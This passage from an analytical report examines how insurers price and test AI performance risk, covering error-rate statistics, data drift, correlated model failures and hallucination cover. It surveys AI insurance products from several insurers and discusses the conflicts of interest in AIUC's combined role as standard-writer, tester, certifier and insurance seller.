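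But 350 errors would be almost impossible if the software had kept performing as it did in the test. At a true rate of 1.5%, the count would normally fall between about 125 and 175, and even at 2% it would rarely exceed 230. So a count of 350 means that something changed or that the test was unrepresentative from the start.

If the insurer thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance of such a change, it has to add €3,000 to the premium, several times what it needs to cover bad luck in sampling. It can't determine from the 2,000 test cases whether the chance is 1 in 20 or 1 in 200, so it has to rely on the review of the developer's process, experience with similar models, and a good deal of judgement.

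### Changed inputs and updated models

The mix of cases can change even if the software stays the same. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 test payslips were photographs and the rest were digital files, and the software made more errors on the photographs. The vendor then wins a customer whose applicants mostly photograph their payslips with their phones.

| | Test cases | Test errors | Error rate | Live cases | Expected live errors |
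|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 400 | 16 | 4% | 6,000 | 240 |
| Digital files | 1,600 | 14 | 0.875% | 4,000 | 35 |
| Total | 2,000 | 30 | 1.5% | 10,000 | 275 |

The expected error rate rises to 2.75%, and the policy pays €30,000 although the software is as good as before. Statisticians call this change in the mix of inputs covariate shift. Singh and colleagues correct for it by giving more weight to the test cases that resemble the new ones. In this example, each photograph would count three times and each digital file half. The insurer can calculate these weights from the new customer's payslips before anyone checks the software's answers.

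In their simulations, the unweighted estimates understated the risk once the inputs had changed substantially. The weighted estimates stayed cautious on average but varied a lot from trial to trial. The researchers also assumed they knew the correct weights. Weighting can't help with a type of case that the test left out. If none of the 2,000 payslips was handwritten, nobody can calculate how the software will handle handwriting.

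In concept drift, the right answer for a given input changes. A house with the same size and location may be worth 15% less a year later. According to the podcast Data Science Conversations, AI house-valuation systems lost more than $300 million by failing to adjust when prices dropped. Reweighting old sales doesn't solve this, because all the old prices are too high. Singh and colleagues leave abrupt changes of this kind to future work, and Ghandwani and colleagues say their method still needs to be extended to drifting data.

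Drift also makes it hard to decide what the policy covers. According to Insurance Business, the insurance for MKIII's model pays for defaults caused by "excess errors", not by interest rates or the wider economy. Yet Munich Re says the cover includes data drift and shifts in borrowers' behaviour. If unemployment rises and borrowers who once looked safe stop paying, the economy has caused the model to make more errors, and the policy would need a rule for dividing the loss.

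A model update calls for new tests, and a quick check may not be enough. In a retest of 200 payslips, the insurer would expect three errors at a rate of 1.5% and four at 2%, so it could hardly tell the two rates apart. It would help if the vendor reran a fixed set of test cases in full after each update, as long as it did not tune the software to those cases.

### Errors that come together

The standard error of 0.27 points assumes that errors are independent, but they often come in groups. If the software misreads one employer's payslip layout, it will probably misread the payslips of everyone who works there.

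Suppose the 2,000 payslips in the test came from 100 employers, 20 from each, with a correlation of 0.2 between errors at the same employer. If the test still found 30 errors, the standard error would be about 2.2 times as large as if errors were independent, or 0.6 percentage points. The chance that the true rate exceeds 2% would then be about 20% by the quick method, rather than 3%.

Different models can also make correlated errors. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), Li, Sarna and Lin, researchers at Munich Re and its subsidiary HSB, trained several kinds of model to predict house prices in California. All the models' errors were positively correlated, some strongly. The researchers then trained eight versions of one model, leaving a different piece of information out of each. These versions' errors were also moderately to strongly correlated, particularly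 when the versions still had the most useful information, on location and income.

If ten banks each build their own mortgage valuation model from the same public sales records, the models may overvalue the same houses in the same month, and an insurer that covers all ten would receive the claims at the same time.

Li and colleagues also adapted large pre-trained models to various tasks and found that models that did well on one task tended to do well on others. This suggests that products built on the same model inherit its strengths and weaknesses. It is weaker evidence that those products would all fail at the same time, because the researchers compared average error rates across base models and did not study what happens when a base model changes. They call the work a starting point, and their experiments used small samples and models they had not tried to make accurate.

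A fault in a shared model could greatly increase an insurer's total claims. Suppose the insurer sells 100 policies like the illustrative one, each with a 5% chance of a €60,000 payout. If the failures are unrelated, it can expect to pay about €300,000 in a typical year. If all 100 products use the same underlying model and an update breaks them all, it owes €6 million at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) notes that such a fault can occur without an outside event. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* rates this accumulation risk as low or manageable at present, partly because insurers can exclude it, but expects that to change quickly.

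### Disputed answers

To count errors, someone has to know the right answers. An applicant's payslip might show a salary of €3,000 and a one-off bonus of €500. If the software reports an income of €3,500, a lender that ignores bonuses will call it an error, but the vendor may not. If only 1% of the 10,000 live cases are disputable, up to 100 errors and €40,000 depend on how the parties resolve them.

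Michael Berger of Munich Re told Emerj that the company looks at how a client labels its data and whether the process will stay stable over the model's life. He also raised the need for incentives to report results truthfully. After the first 200 errors, each further error adds €400 to the payout, and the party that receives the payout often holds the data. An insurer could protect itself by setting written labelling rules and having an independent reviewer check a sample.

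Checking only a sample makes the error count uncertain again. If a reviewer checks 1,000 of the live payslips and finds 35 errors, the best estimate for all 10,000 is still 350, but anything from about 236 to 464 is plausible. The payout could then be anywhere from roughly €14,000 to €106,000. The policy can state that the sample figure is final. Mosaic and Munich Re promise to settle claims quickly, which is most believable where the correct answer becomes known without a separate check, as when a house is sold or a customer reports a fraudulent payment.

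### Generative AI

Many tasks that companies now give to generative AI have no single right answer. Two good summaries of the same loan application, for example, may have almost no sentences in common. Munich Re says the performance of generative AI is also harder to measure because one model handles many different tasks, people disagree about quality, and most products depend on a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) that another company maintains.

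Munich Re's solution is to narrow the task so that errors can be counted. The evaluation should cover one specified task, and the developer should restrict the topics and format of user inputs. Munich Re and the developer then design the tests together and define what counts as a hallucination, false information or harmful content. For a chatbot that answers questions about a lender's mortgage terms, a hallucination might be any statement about fees or rates that contradicts the published terms. Reviewers could mark 2,000 answers against that definition, and the earlier calculation would then apply.

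Munich Re suggests that the expected answer could be a numerical representation inside the model rather than one fixed text, so that differently worded answers could count as correct. This could save a lot of manual checking, but "a fee applies" and "no fee applies" may have similar representations, so people would still need to check the important cases.

The tests should cover the whole range of permitted inputs, or at least a representative sample. Where the data are too sensitive to share, as in medicine or law, Munich Re would accept continuous testing with human feedback. These conditions suit a chatbot with a narrow task much better than an agent that handles an entire mortgage application, because the agent's possible inputs and actions are far more varied.

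For products built on someone else's foundation model, Munich Re requires closer monitoring and can pause the guarantee or policy, adjust the threshold, or adjust the fee if the underlying model gets worse. All three options protect the insurer, but a pause could leave the vendor without cover when it most needs it. If the vendor has promised its customers that no more than 2% of answers will be wrong, and the foundation model deteriorates, the vendor may still owe them compensation after Munich Re has suspended its cover. To avoid this, the vendor would need a matching right to suspend its own promise, which would make the promise less valuable to customers.

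Munich Re's *Generating content with AI* also lists newer research on error estimates that remain valid when a language model is used on unfamiliar data. These estimates could reduce the need for a pause by showing sooner how far performance has fallen.

Under the 2024 approach, hallucinations were covered only if damage had occurred and the model had missed its agreed level of performance, so one costly false statement alone would not have qualified.

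Bias and copyright risks are even harder to insure this way, because legal liability does not depend simply on whether a measured rate is too high. Researchers have many definitions of fairness, some of which are incompatible, and a model could meet the agreed definition while its user still lost a discrimination lawsuit. For copyright, an insurer can test how often a model's output closely resembles protected works, but a court may judge similarity differently.

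In 2024 Munich Re wanted to wait for more court decisions before moving from performance cover to full liability insurance for these risks. It now offers a policy for copyright lawsuits over "substantially similar" output, which also pays legal costs. The policy description refers to the model's output, so the policy would not obviously cover a lawsuit over the works used to train the model.

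## Other AI insurance since 2024 and what its underwriters examine

Most other insurers that have added AI cover since 2024 look at how the buyer manages the AI, what the buyer uses it for, or how often people sue similar companies. They do not appear to test the AI before offering cover.

### AI wording in cyber policies

In early 2024 the cyber insurer Coalition introduced an endorsement (an addition that changes an existing policy) for security breaches by attackers who use generative AI, according to Reed Smith's *Insurers explore new AI coverage options*. For example, a criminal might use a language model to write an email that tricks an employee into giving up a password. The quality of the buyer's own AI does not affect such a claim, so Coalition would have little reason to test it.

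AXA XL (2024) announced an endorsement to its cyber policy on 21 October 2024 for companies that build their own generative AI. It covers data poisoning, in which an attacker contaminates the data that a model learns from; negligently training a model on copyrighted or licensed material without permission; and liability under the European Union's AI Act. Neither the announcement nor the product sheet, AXA XL's *Gen AI endorsement for CyberRiskConnect*, gives a coverage limit or mentions a technical test.

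The three risks do not include ordinary wrong answers. If a bank trains its own chatbot, the endorsement may help when a saboteur corrupts the training data, but the bank would need E&O cover if the chatbot misstates a mortgage rate because it isn't very good.

Companies that rent their AI cannot use the endorsement, which excludes risks from ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, according to Insurance Post's *Axa XL extends cyber cover to internal GenAI risks*. CSIS explains that an underwriter can check the training data and validation of a model that the buyer controls, but neither of them can inspect a rented model. CSIS objects that excluding rented models leaves out the customers most likely to need cover. This objection applies to AI insurance in general, but less to this endorsement, because two of the three risks it covers arise in training. A company that only uses ChatGPT needs protection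 against bad outputs, which the endorsement doesn't offer to anyone.

### Testudo and lawsuits against similar companies

Testudo, a Lloyd's coverholder, insures companies that rent their AI. It launched its policy in January 2026 with the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, for medium-sized and large companies that deploy generative AI. The limit at launch was $8.5 million for American companies, according to Insurance Insider's *Testudo launches AI-focused GL cover backed by Lloyd’s*. The limit rose to $9.25 million when the insurers Atrium and QBE joined Apollo in backing the policy.

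The policy covers legal costs and damages from third-party claims over AI-generated outputs, according to Coverager's *Testudo expands AI liability capacity with Atrium and QBE*. CSIS adds that it is a "claims-made" policy, which means the claim must arrive while the policy is in force. If a chatbot misleads a customer in November and the customer sues in March, a company that let its policy lapse in January would have no cover.

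This trigger does not appear to depend on how well the AI performs. Subject to its exclusions, Testudo's policy seems to cover a single costly mistake by an otherwise accurate chatbot, which Armilla's original liability policy probably did not cover. A buyer may therefore get broader protection from an insurer that never measures the buyer's AI.

Testudo relies mainly on a database of lawsuits, regulatory action and incidents involving companies' use of AI, according to Insurance Edge's *US News* (2025). The company has not published a pricing formula, but invented figures can illustrate the basic method. If 1,000 retailers use chatbots, customers sued 12 of them last year, and each lawsuit cost $500,000 in fees and damages, the expected cost is $6,000 per retailer.

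This calculation uses how often a failure leads to a lawsuit and what the lawsuit costs, neither of which red-teaming can measure. It does not use the chatbots' failure rate. Court records would show the 12 lawsuits but not how many retailers use chatbots. If 3,000 retailers use them rather than 1,000, the expected cost falls to $2,000 each. The figure of $500,000 per lawsuit is also uncertain because many settlements are confidential.

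The trend is even harder to estimate. Reinsurance News (2025) reported that Testudo's data showed 23% more generative AI lawsuits in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. Testudo's growth figure for all of 2025 was 137%, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. If the number of retailers stayed the same, 23% growth would raise the expected cost from $6,000 to about $7,400, and 137% growth would raise it to about $14,200.

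Lawsuit data also can't distinguish between two retailers in the same state and industry, even if one retailer's chatbot makes five times as many mistakes. Testudo may have another way to tell them apart. FinTech Global's *Testudo expands AI liability capacity to $9.25m* (2026) quotes a QBE underwriter who mentions Testudo's "AI risk scoring and reporting tools" but doesn't say what goes into the score.

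### AI as part of ordinary cover

CFC, a specialist insurer based in London, began adding explicit AI cover to its existing policies in June 2026, and CSIS counts seven product lines with such cover. CFC added AI wording to its intellectual property policy in September (Recamara, 2026, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*). These additions replace silent cover with affirmative cover without requiring customers to buy a separate policy. A claim over a chatbot's bad advice could then go to the same policy as one over an employee's bad advice.

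*Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, a guide the insurer Chubb published in April 2026, makes the general case for this approach. It argues that AI mostly makes existing risks worse and does not create a separate kind of claim. For example, it is still a crime loss if a criminal uses AI to imitate an executive's voice and get payroll to send money, and still a privacy incident if a chatbot reveals customers' personal details. AI can make these losses larger because it can repeat one mistake across thousands of transactions before anyone notices.

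On this view, an underwriter should mainly ask how the company is run. Chubb advises buyers to document who is responsible for each use of AI, check their vendors, restrict staff to approved tools, and confirm unusual payments through a second channel. It also tells them to ask whether the insurer will make such controls "warranties". Here, a warranty is a promise by the policyholder to the insurer, and a policyholder that breaks it can lose its cover. According to CSIS, underwriters at Beazley already ask a structured set of questions about AI governance as a condition of cover.

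Chubb's approach differs most clearly from Munich Re's on drift. If a model gets worse and customers lose money, Chubb expects a dispute over whether the company's monitoring was "reasonable". Under Munich Re's aiSure policy, the main question would be whether the error rate had passed the agreed threshold. A careful company with a bad model might therefore do well under Chubb's approach, and a careless company with a good model might do well under Munich Re's.

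Chubb's guide does not guarantee that Chubb's policies will cover AI. Chubb was among the carriers that asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI losses. The guide comes from Chubb's European business, so the guide and the request may apply to different customers.

### HSB's policy for small businesses

HSB, a subsidiary of Munich Re, announced AI liability cover for small and medium-sized companies in March 2026. It covers lawsuits over bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, in which HSB includes copyright infringement. HSB sells the cover only through other insurers, which add it to their business policies once regulators approve.

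In one of HSB's examples, an appliance shop employee asks a chatbot how to install a dishwasher. The instructions are wrong, and the customer's home floods. In another, an AI-controlled air conditioning system leaves condensation on the floor, and somebody slips.

HSB's product page presents the cover as a response to the new ISO exclusions, which apply to generative AI, but some of its examples don't fit them well. The dishwasher claim clearly involves generative AI, but an air conditioning controller probably doesn't, and the cleaning robot that hits a shopper in another example may not either. An ordinary general liability policy might still cover the controller and robot accidents unless the carrier had added a broader exclusion, such as W.R. Berkley's.

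HSB does not state a coverage limit or mention testing the customer's AI. Its parent clearly knows how to test AI, so HSB more likely has no test because of who the customer is and the type of cover. For example, a shop owner who uses a public chatbot a few times a week has no model to submit and no record of the chatbot's errors.

### PICC and state-supported insurance in China

The People's Insurance Company of China (PICC), a state-controlled insurer, has piloted generative AI insurance for claims over intellectual property and people's likenesses and reputations, according to CSIS. In September 2026 it launched a separate product for AI applications and signed the first policy, the Securities Times reported. On 20 October it presented a broader plan at a forum in Beijing, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026).

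The plan covers harm to third parties and the AI provider's own costs. "When AI causes trouble, does insurance pay?" (translated title), a 2026 article in the Chinese newspaper Economic Daily, gives an example of each.

PICC provides liability cover totalling just over 1 million yuan (roughly $140,000) to a Shenzhen company whose voice agent calls customers of banks, telecoms companies and carmakers. PICC pays if the AI's output, through negligence, infringes someone's rights, or misleads someone and directly causes injury or property loss. When setting the terms, it considers the AI's purpose, the content it produces and how much data it handles.

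The other example is an AI agent in Hangzhou that analyses the prices of farm produce and checks what buyers pay. Its operator used to bear the costs when it got a price wrong. PICC now covers repairs, refunds and expert assessments that meet the contract's terms. For this agent, PICC varies the premium according to the model's parameters and actual performance as well as its use. Neither the performance measure nor the premium is public.

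PICC's willingness to insure AI may partly reflect government policy. CSIS reports that in March 2026 four Chinese government bodies issued guidelines that name AI as a priority for specialised insurance. PICC, which is state-controlled, might therefore offer cover before it has enough data to price it well, so its policies are weaker evidence that an underwriter judged the AI a good risk.

Another Chinese insurer, China United, uses an exclusion to encourage testing. Its *AI System Product Liability Insurance Terms* cover companies that make or sell AI systems when an accident injures someone or damages property, but exclude losses from products that nobody inspected before sale. The insurer can therefore leave the inspection to the manufacturer and check the records only if there is a claim. This costs it very little, but it may not discover a poor inspection until someone has been hurt.

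### How many insurers examine the AI

"Not stated" in the table refers to the announcements and reports named above. The policies and application forms may contain more detail.

| Product | Date | Buyer | Trigger | Limit | What the insurer examines in the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition endorsement | Early 2024 | Cyber policyholders | Breach by attackers using generative AI | Not stated | Not stated |
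| AXA XL endorsement | October 2024 | Companies building their own generative AI | Data poisoning, usage rights infringement, EU AI Act liability | Not stated | Not stated |
| Testudo liability policy | January 2026 | Medium-sized and large deployers | Third-party claim over AI output | $9.25 million | Possibly a risk score |
| HSB liability cover | March 2026 | Small and medium-sized companies | Lawsuit over injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury | Not stated | Not stated |
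| CFC policy wording | From June 2026 | Holders of several CFC policies | Presumably that of each policy | Not stated | Not stated |
| PICC liability cover | October 2026 | AI service providers | Negligent output that infringes rights or causes injury or loss | Just over 1 million yuan in one case | Use, content and data volume |
| PICC cover for own costs | October 2026 | AI service providers | Costs of correcting the AI's errors | Not stated | Model parameters and actual performance |

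Of these seven products, only PICC's cover for a provider's own costs is publicly known to have terms that depend on how well the AI works. Testudo's terms might also depend on this, through its risk score. A customer who sees a vendor's proof of insurance from one of the others learns that an insurer may pay certain claims, but almost nothing about how often the AI is wrong.

Insurers seem most likely to measure performance when poor performance triggers payment, as with PICC's cover for the pricing agent, Munich Re's aiSure and Armilla's warranty. When a lawsuit triggers payment, most insurers look at the buyer or its industry. AIUC is the main exception, because it requires technical tests for what is apparently liability insurance.

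### The case for asking instead of testing

Testing can cost far more than a small policy brings in, while a form costs the insurer almost nothing. Armilla's assessments cost $10,000 to $20,000 in 2024, and the cheapest AI policies cost a few hundred dollars a year. A $10,000 test would use up 20 years of premiums from a customer paying $500 a year.

A form can also capture differences that matter more than the failure rate. Economic Daily points out that the same customer service AI may carry completely different risks when it answers ordinary product questions and when it sells financial products. Suppose it fails in 50 of 10,000 conversations, a rate of 0.5%. A shop that loses $20 per failure would lose $1,000, while a lender that loses $2,000 per failure would lose $100,000. Asking what the AI is for can therefore reveal a hundredfold difference in expected losses, whereas a test that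 distinguished a 0.1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate would reveal only a fivefold difference.

Testing a company's own AI does not help underwriters assess some losses, such as when a criminal uses a cloned voice to steal money, because what matters there is the company's call-back procedure.

A company can test a model it rents, so insurers would have a weaker argument if they claimed otherwise. The company can't inspect the training data, but it can ask the finished chatbot 1,000 questions and count the wrong answers, which is roughly how AIUC tests agents built on other companies' models. Customers could also share the cost, so a $20,000 test of a chatbot used by 5,000 shops would cost each shop $4. A shared test would catch faults in the common product but miss mistakes that come from each shop's own prices and returns policy.

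The main problem with forms is that two companies can give identical answers and still have very different AI systems. If a form covers only use and governance, an insurer could put a lender whose chatbot fails in 0.1% of conversations in the same class as one whose chatbot fails in 0.5%, so adverse selection would remain a problem. The person filling in the form may also not know the answers, and questionnaires have a mixed record in cyber insurance.

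An insurer could get some of the benefit of a test by asking applicants for the measured error rate, how many cases they checked, and who did the checking. Applicants would choose their own samples, so some would report flattering figures. The insurer could repeat the check itself for its largest policies, where the premium would cover the cost.

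## Who pays, and whether tester, certifier and insurer are independent

A vendor pays AIUC for an AIUC-1 certificate, and AIUC also earns money if the vendor then buys insurance. So AIUC has a reason to accept applicants it ought to refuse. Its founders reply that bad certificates would cost them money. The strength of that reply depends on how much of a loss AIUC would bear, which it has not disclosed.

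### Who does what at AIUC, Armilla and Munich Re

AIUC's founders described its fees in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution hosted by Nathan Labenz, an investor in the company. The firm that builds the AI pays an annual fee based on what the product can do and how much work the certification will take. Labenz guessed that fees start in five figures and reach six for larger products, and Kvist, one of the founders, said this was broadly right. Insurance is a second annual payment. AIUC was also experimenting with a third payment, for certifying an agent as configured for a particular customer, such as a bank that wants to know how a voice agent handles the bank's policies.

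The table compares AIUC with Armilla and with Munich Re's aiSure.

| | AIUC | Armilla | aiSure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria | AIUC, with advice from a consortium | Armilla, with a performance threshold for each warranty | Munich Re and the policyholder, for each policy |
| Who runs the tests | AIUC | Armilla for warranties; for liability policies, possibly a partner or the applicant | The developer supplies results, and Munich Re reviews them |
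| Who chooses the auditor | The vendor, from firms AIUC has accredited | No separate auditor known | No separate auditor known |
| Who pays for tests and audit | The vendor pays AIUC and presumably also the auditor | The vendor, for warranties in 2024; otherwise not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Who issues the result | AIUC, after the auditor's report | Armilla | Munich Re, as an offer of cover |
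| Who earns commission | AIUC, reportedly; rate not disclosed | Presumably Armilla; rate not disclosed | Presumably brokers and partners; rates not disclosed |
| Who pays claims | Partner carriers, reportedly including Beazley; full list not disclosed | Chaucer, AXIS Capital and Convex, for liability policies | Munich Re; its split with Mosaic is not disclosed |

Munich Re combines most of these roles, and this does little harm. CSIS cites a mortgage-screening tool that Munich Re both evaluated and insures. Munich Re pays the claims if it misjudged the tool, so it has a strong reason to evaluate it carefully. A conflict of interest arises when the firm that judges the risk doesn't bear it, and is more serious when outsiders rely on the judgement.

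Like AIUC, Armilla evaluates products and then sells policies backed by other companies' capital. But its carriers are public, and two of its backers, Chaucer and Greenlight Re, own part of it, which may give them a better view of how it evaluates. If Armilla itself does the "independent certification" it says each policy includes, that certification is independent of the vendor but not of the company selling the policy.

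### The objection from Korman and Zeltser

Zack Korman, a security researcher, argues that AIUC has a conflict of interest at every step, because it writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser repeats the argument in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* and considers these incentives the most important question about the certificate.

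AIUC has a conflict of interest at each step. As author of the standard, it can sell more certificates if the requirements are easy to meet. As tester, it has to decide when to stop, which Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution is a judgement call, ultimately settled in the market by how much assurance buyers want and what people will pay for. As certifier, it has room to be lenient because there is no published pass mark. As a seller of insurance, it loses a possible customer whenever it refuses a certificate.

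AIUC also helps some vendors pass. Dattani recalled a customer with two or three employees that needed hands-on help to put the required security measures in place and fix the problems the tests had found. AIUC then had to judge an agent whose safeguards it had helped build. The help probably made the agent safer, but accountants call this a self-review threat to independence, because people tend to go easy on their own work.

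Some of the companies that AIUC certifies also have a say in its standard. Dattani said that the quarterly revisions draw on suggestions from the builders of certified agents, academic researchers, and security leaders at large companies that buy agents. When KPMG announced its own certificate, it also announced that it would join AIUC's consortium of more than 250 such leaders. The builders' suggestions are useful because they know which safeguards work, but they have an interest in requirements that they already meet. The buyers should favor stricter requirements because they suffer when an agent fails, though a consortium member can be both a buyer and a certificate holder, as KPMG is.

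The conflict of interest continues after certification. Mindgard notes that AIUC has not published what happens when a vendor fails a quarterly test, such as whether the vendor gets time to fix the fault. AIUC would have to decide whether to withdraw the certificate of a paying client that it may also have insured.

A claim could create another conflict. Suppose a certified agent leaks customer records, and the carrier wants to know whether the vendor had kept up its safeguards. AIUC's quarterly test records might be the best evidence. If AIUC earns more when claims are low, it gains when the carrier rejects the claim, even though the policyholder paid AIUC for those tests. The carrier presumably decides the claim, but AIUC could influence the decision.

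The closest precedent Zeltser gives is the credit rating business, in which a bond's issuer pays the agency that rates it. This arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Labenz, who used to work in financial services, raised the same problem with AIUC's founders and added that competition had made it worse, because an issuer that disliked one agency's rating could threaten to switch to another.

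A vendor can't do quite the same with AIUC-1, because only AIUC issues the certificate. The vendor can choose a lenient auditor, but AIUC runs the tests. This protection may not last, because Mindgard expects competing standards for agents, most likely from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency. If several private certifiers followed, buyers would no longer depend on one company's judgement, but vendors could look for the easiest test.

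Kvist replied to Labenz that the rating agency Moody's had no financial stake in its ratings beyond its customers' trust, whereas AIUC has "skin in the game" through its insurance. He prefers to compare AIUC with Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Fire insurers set up UL when electric wiring began to burn houses down, and its mark still appears on light bulbs.

Dattani said in the same interview that insurers had historically funded the standards and the auditors, which weakens the comparison with Underwriters Laboratories. A laboratory that fire insurers paid for had little reason to please a lamp maker. At AIUC the vendor pays, as a bond issuer pays for its rating, so the reply depends entirely on the insurance.

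### How much of a loss AIUC bears

AIUC doesn't pay claims from its own capital. Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution that AIUC would become a managing general agent (MGA) and that established insurers would provide the capital, since they can spread AI losses across many other kinds of risk. The insurers would pay AIUC based on their profit from its policies, so it would get much less or nothing after large losses.

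This supports Mindgard's report of a commission that depends on losses, although Dattani was describing a plan. Mindgard also reports a commission on premiums, which AIUC does not appear to have confirmed. Such commissions are normal for an MGA, and Dattani's "much less" suggests that AIUC would still be paid something in a bad year. Neither the commission rates nor AIUC's current contract with its carriers is public.

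If a carrier pays a $10 million claim on a certified agent, AIUC pays none of it, as far as outsiders can tell. AIUC loses profit commission it would otherwise have earned, but it can't lose more than that unless its contract makes it pay some commission back.

A vendor that buys insurance could ask how the seller is paid. Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *What content should be included in the written compensation disclosure?* lists what certain sellers of insurance must tell a customer in writing, including the full fee, the full commission, the name of the insurer that pays the commission, and whether the seller may receive more commission later. It isn't clear that such a rule would cover a certification fee, but these are ordinary facts for an insurance customer to have, and they would answer most of the open questions about AIUC.

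Even a large stake in insured losses would not expose AIUC to the losses of a certificate holder that has bought no insurance. ElevenLabs is the only company publicly known to hold both a certificate and a policy. If Cursor or Harvey has no policy through AIUC and its agent fails, AIUC's carriers have no claim to pay and AIUC loses no commission. AIUC would lose some of its customers' trust, but Kvist said that kind of loss was not enough to discipline Moody's.

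### When a doubtful applicant is worth accepting

This example uses invented figures to show how large AIUC's stake would have to be. A certifier can earn a $50,000 fee from an applicant, plus a $30,000 commission if the applicant also buys insurance. The certifier has doubts about the applicant's agent and expects it to cause $400,000 in insured losses over the year.

If the certifier bears a share *s* of those losses, accepting the applicant costs it *s* × $400,000 and earns it $80,000. Refusal is the better choice only when

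*s* × $400,000 > $80,000, or *s* > 20%.

A certifier that bore 5% of losses would expect to lose $20,000 and net $60,000 by accepting. If it bore 30%, it would expect to lose $120,000, which is $40,000 more than it earned.

The threshold could be lower if vendors owe the $50,000 fee whether or not they pass. Kvist said that vendors commit for a year before the process starts, but AIUC hasn't said publicly whether it charges vendors that fail. If it does, only the $30,000 commission depends on the decision, and the threshold drops to 7.5%. The certifier would still risk losing future fees, because a vendor that fails is unlikely to come back next year.

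A share of the carrier's profit gives a weaker incentive than the same share of its losses, because profit also includes the premium. Suppose the $30,000 commission is 15% of a $200,000 premium. The carrier keeps $170,000 and expects to pay $400,000, so it expects to lose $230,000 on this policy. If the certifier receives 20% of the profit on the carrier's whole portfolio, certifying the doubtful applicant lowers that payment by $46,000, but the certifier still comes out $34,000 ahead. It would need about 35% of the profit before it earned more by refusing the applicant.

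This assumes that the losses arrive steadily, as they might if a shop's agent regularly issued wrong refunds. If the applicant instead had a 4% chance of a single $10 million claim, the expected cost would still be $400,000. Suppose the certifier would otherwise receive $500,000 in profit commission this year. The claim would wipe that out, but at a 4% chance, the certifier's average loss is only $20,000. In the other 96% of cases, the applicant's premium adds $34,000 to the commission. Accepting the doubtful applicant would therefore raise the certifier's expected profit commission by almost $13,000, while the carrier would expect to lose $230,000.

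AIUC's reply therefore works better for small, frequent failures than for rare, ruinous ones. Some contracts deduct a loss from later years' profits, which would help, but it is not public whether AIUC's contract does.

AIUC could lose more than the money from one policy. Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that if losses were large, insurers would stop working with AIUC and it would go out of business. Suppose the certifier's relationship with its carriers is worth $3 million in future earnings, and one bad certificate raises the chance of losing it by two percentage points. That adds $60,000 to the expected cost of accepting the doubtful applicant. The certifier then needs to bear only 5% of the losses, or $20,000, for its costs to match the $80,000 it earns.

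The carriers' power to withdraw could therefore be the main check on careless testing, provided they notice it. Claims alone would be a slow and unreliable signal, because a liability claim can take years and a carrier with 20 policies and one large claim can't easily tell careless testing from bad luck. It would learn more by reading the full test results before each sale, or by paying another firm to repeat some of AIUC's tests. AIUC's carriers may already do this, but none has said so publicly. A young company that needs sales to raise its next round of funding may also care less than an established insurer about claims that arrive in three years.

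On the other hand, a scandal over one certificate could reduce the value of all the others, including those of vendors that never bought insurance. AIUC has much more to lose from such a scandal than a large firm for which certification is a sideline. The combination gives it some reason to be strict with insured agents, but not enough to treat the problem as solved. It could make a much stronger case by publishing its share of losses or committing to pay a fixed part of every claim.

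### Auditors and the accounting profession's rules

The auditor is the only outside party in the AIUC-1 process, and it only collects evidence and reports on it. In *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, the British certification company BSI describes its role as auditing operational controls, meaning the vendor's policies and processes. An auditor could report that a vendor keeps poor logs, but it would normally have to rely on AIUC for how often attacks on the agent succeeded.

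The auditor also depends on two parties that would like the vendor to pass. The vendor chooses the auditor and may not hire it again after a harsh report. AIUC accredits the auditor and earns nothing from a vendor that gives up on certification. Vendors have a growing number of auditors to choose from. Coalfire (2026), a cybersecurity company, received provisional accreditation in May.

AIUC has a reason to want competent auditors, because poor evidence would make its decisions worse. It could remove a careless firm's accreditation, but no outside body appears to check how it uses this power. By contrast, three national accreditation bodies have separately approved BSI to certify companies against ISO 42001, the AI management standard.

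Schellman and Sensiba are accounting firms, so they answer to somebody besides AIUC for at least some of their work. An accountant who gives an opinion on a company's controls, as in a SOC 2 report, must be independent of that company. According to the Journal of Accountancy, a licensing regime oversees the profession's independence "in fact and appearance". The rule on appearance is stricter. An accountant who owned shares in a vendor might still judge its controls fairly, but an informed outsider would have reason to doubt it, so the accountant should not take the job.

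AIUC would find it hard to meet that test, because an informed outsider could reasonably doubt the independence of a certifier that earns a commission when a company it has certified buys insurance. AIUC is not an accounting firm, so the commission doesn't break the profession's rules. But its role is very different from the one that buyers of SOC 2 reports may have in mind.

It is less clear how much the rules protect an AIUC-1 audit. Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* promises independence under the accountants' code of conduct, but it covers a different service, in which Sensiba runs agreed checks on an AI product and reports the results. Schellman says it acts only as an independent assessor and doesn't sell consulting to the companies it assesses, which would avoid the self-review problem that AIUC has with its smaller customers. BSI isn't an accounting firm, so an AIUC-1 auditor apparently doesn't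 need an accounting licence, and a buyer can't assume the same rules apply to every audit.

Companies choose and pay their SOC 2 auditors too. Accountants' rules stop an auditor from holding certain other interests in a client, and breaking them puts the auditor's licence at risk, but the rules don't remove the pressure to keep a paying client. The Journal of Accountancy has reported accountants' warnings that the push for high-volume SOC work, sold as "fast and easy", may reduce quality and objectivity.

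The joint certification with the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, should at least apply accountants' rules to the part of the work that SOC 2 covers. An accountant who ignored an obvious weakness there could face discipline from someone other than AIUC. Neither organisation appears to have announced any change to the other roles, so AIUC presumably still writes AIUC-1, runs its technical tests and sells the insurance. Bramwell reports that the partners call the joint review "independent", but they have not yet given enough support for that claim as it applies to the technical tests.

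From 15 December 2026, according to the Journal of Accountancy, a revised definition will clarify who belongs to an accountant's "attest engagement team" and so has to meet the independence requirements. It is unsettled whether AIUC's testers would count as members. If they did, they might have to meet the requirements, which would be difficult for a company paid by the client's insurer. If they didn't, the accountant would be relying on tests from a firm with a financial interest in the client. The AICPA could avoid the problem by having a different firm run the tests, and the pilot would be a good time to try that.

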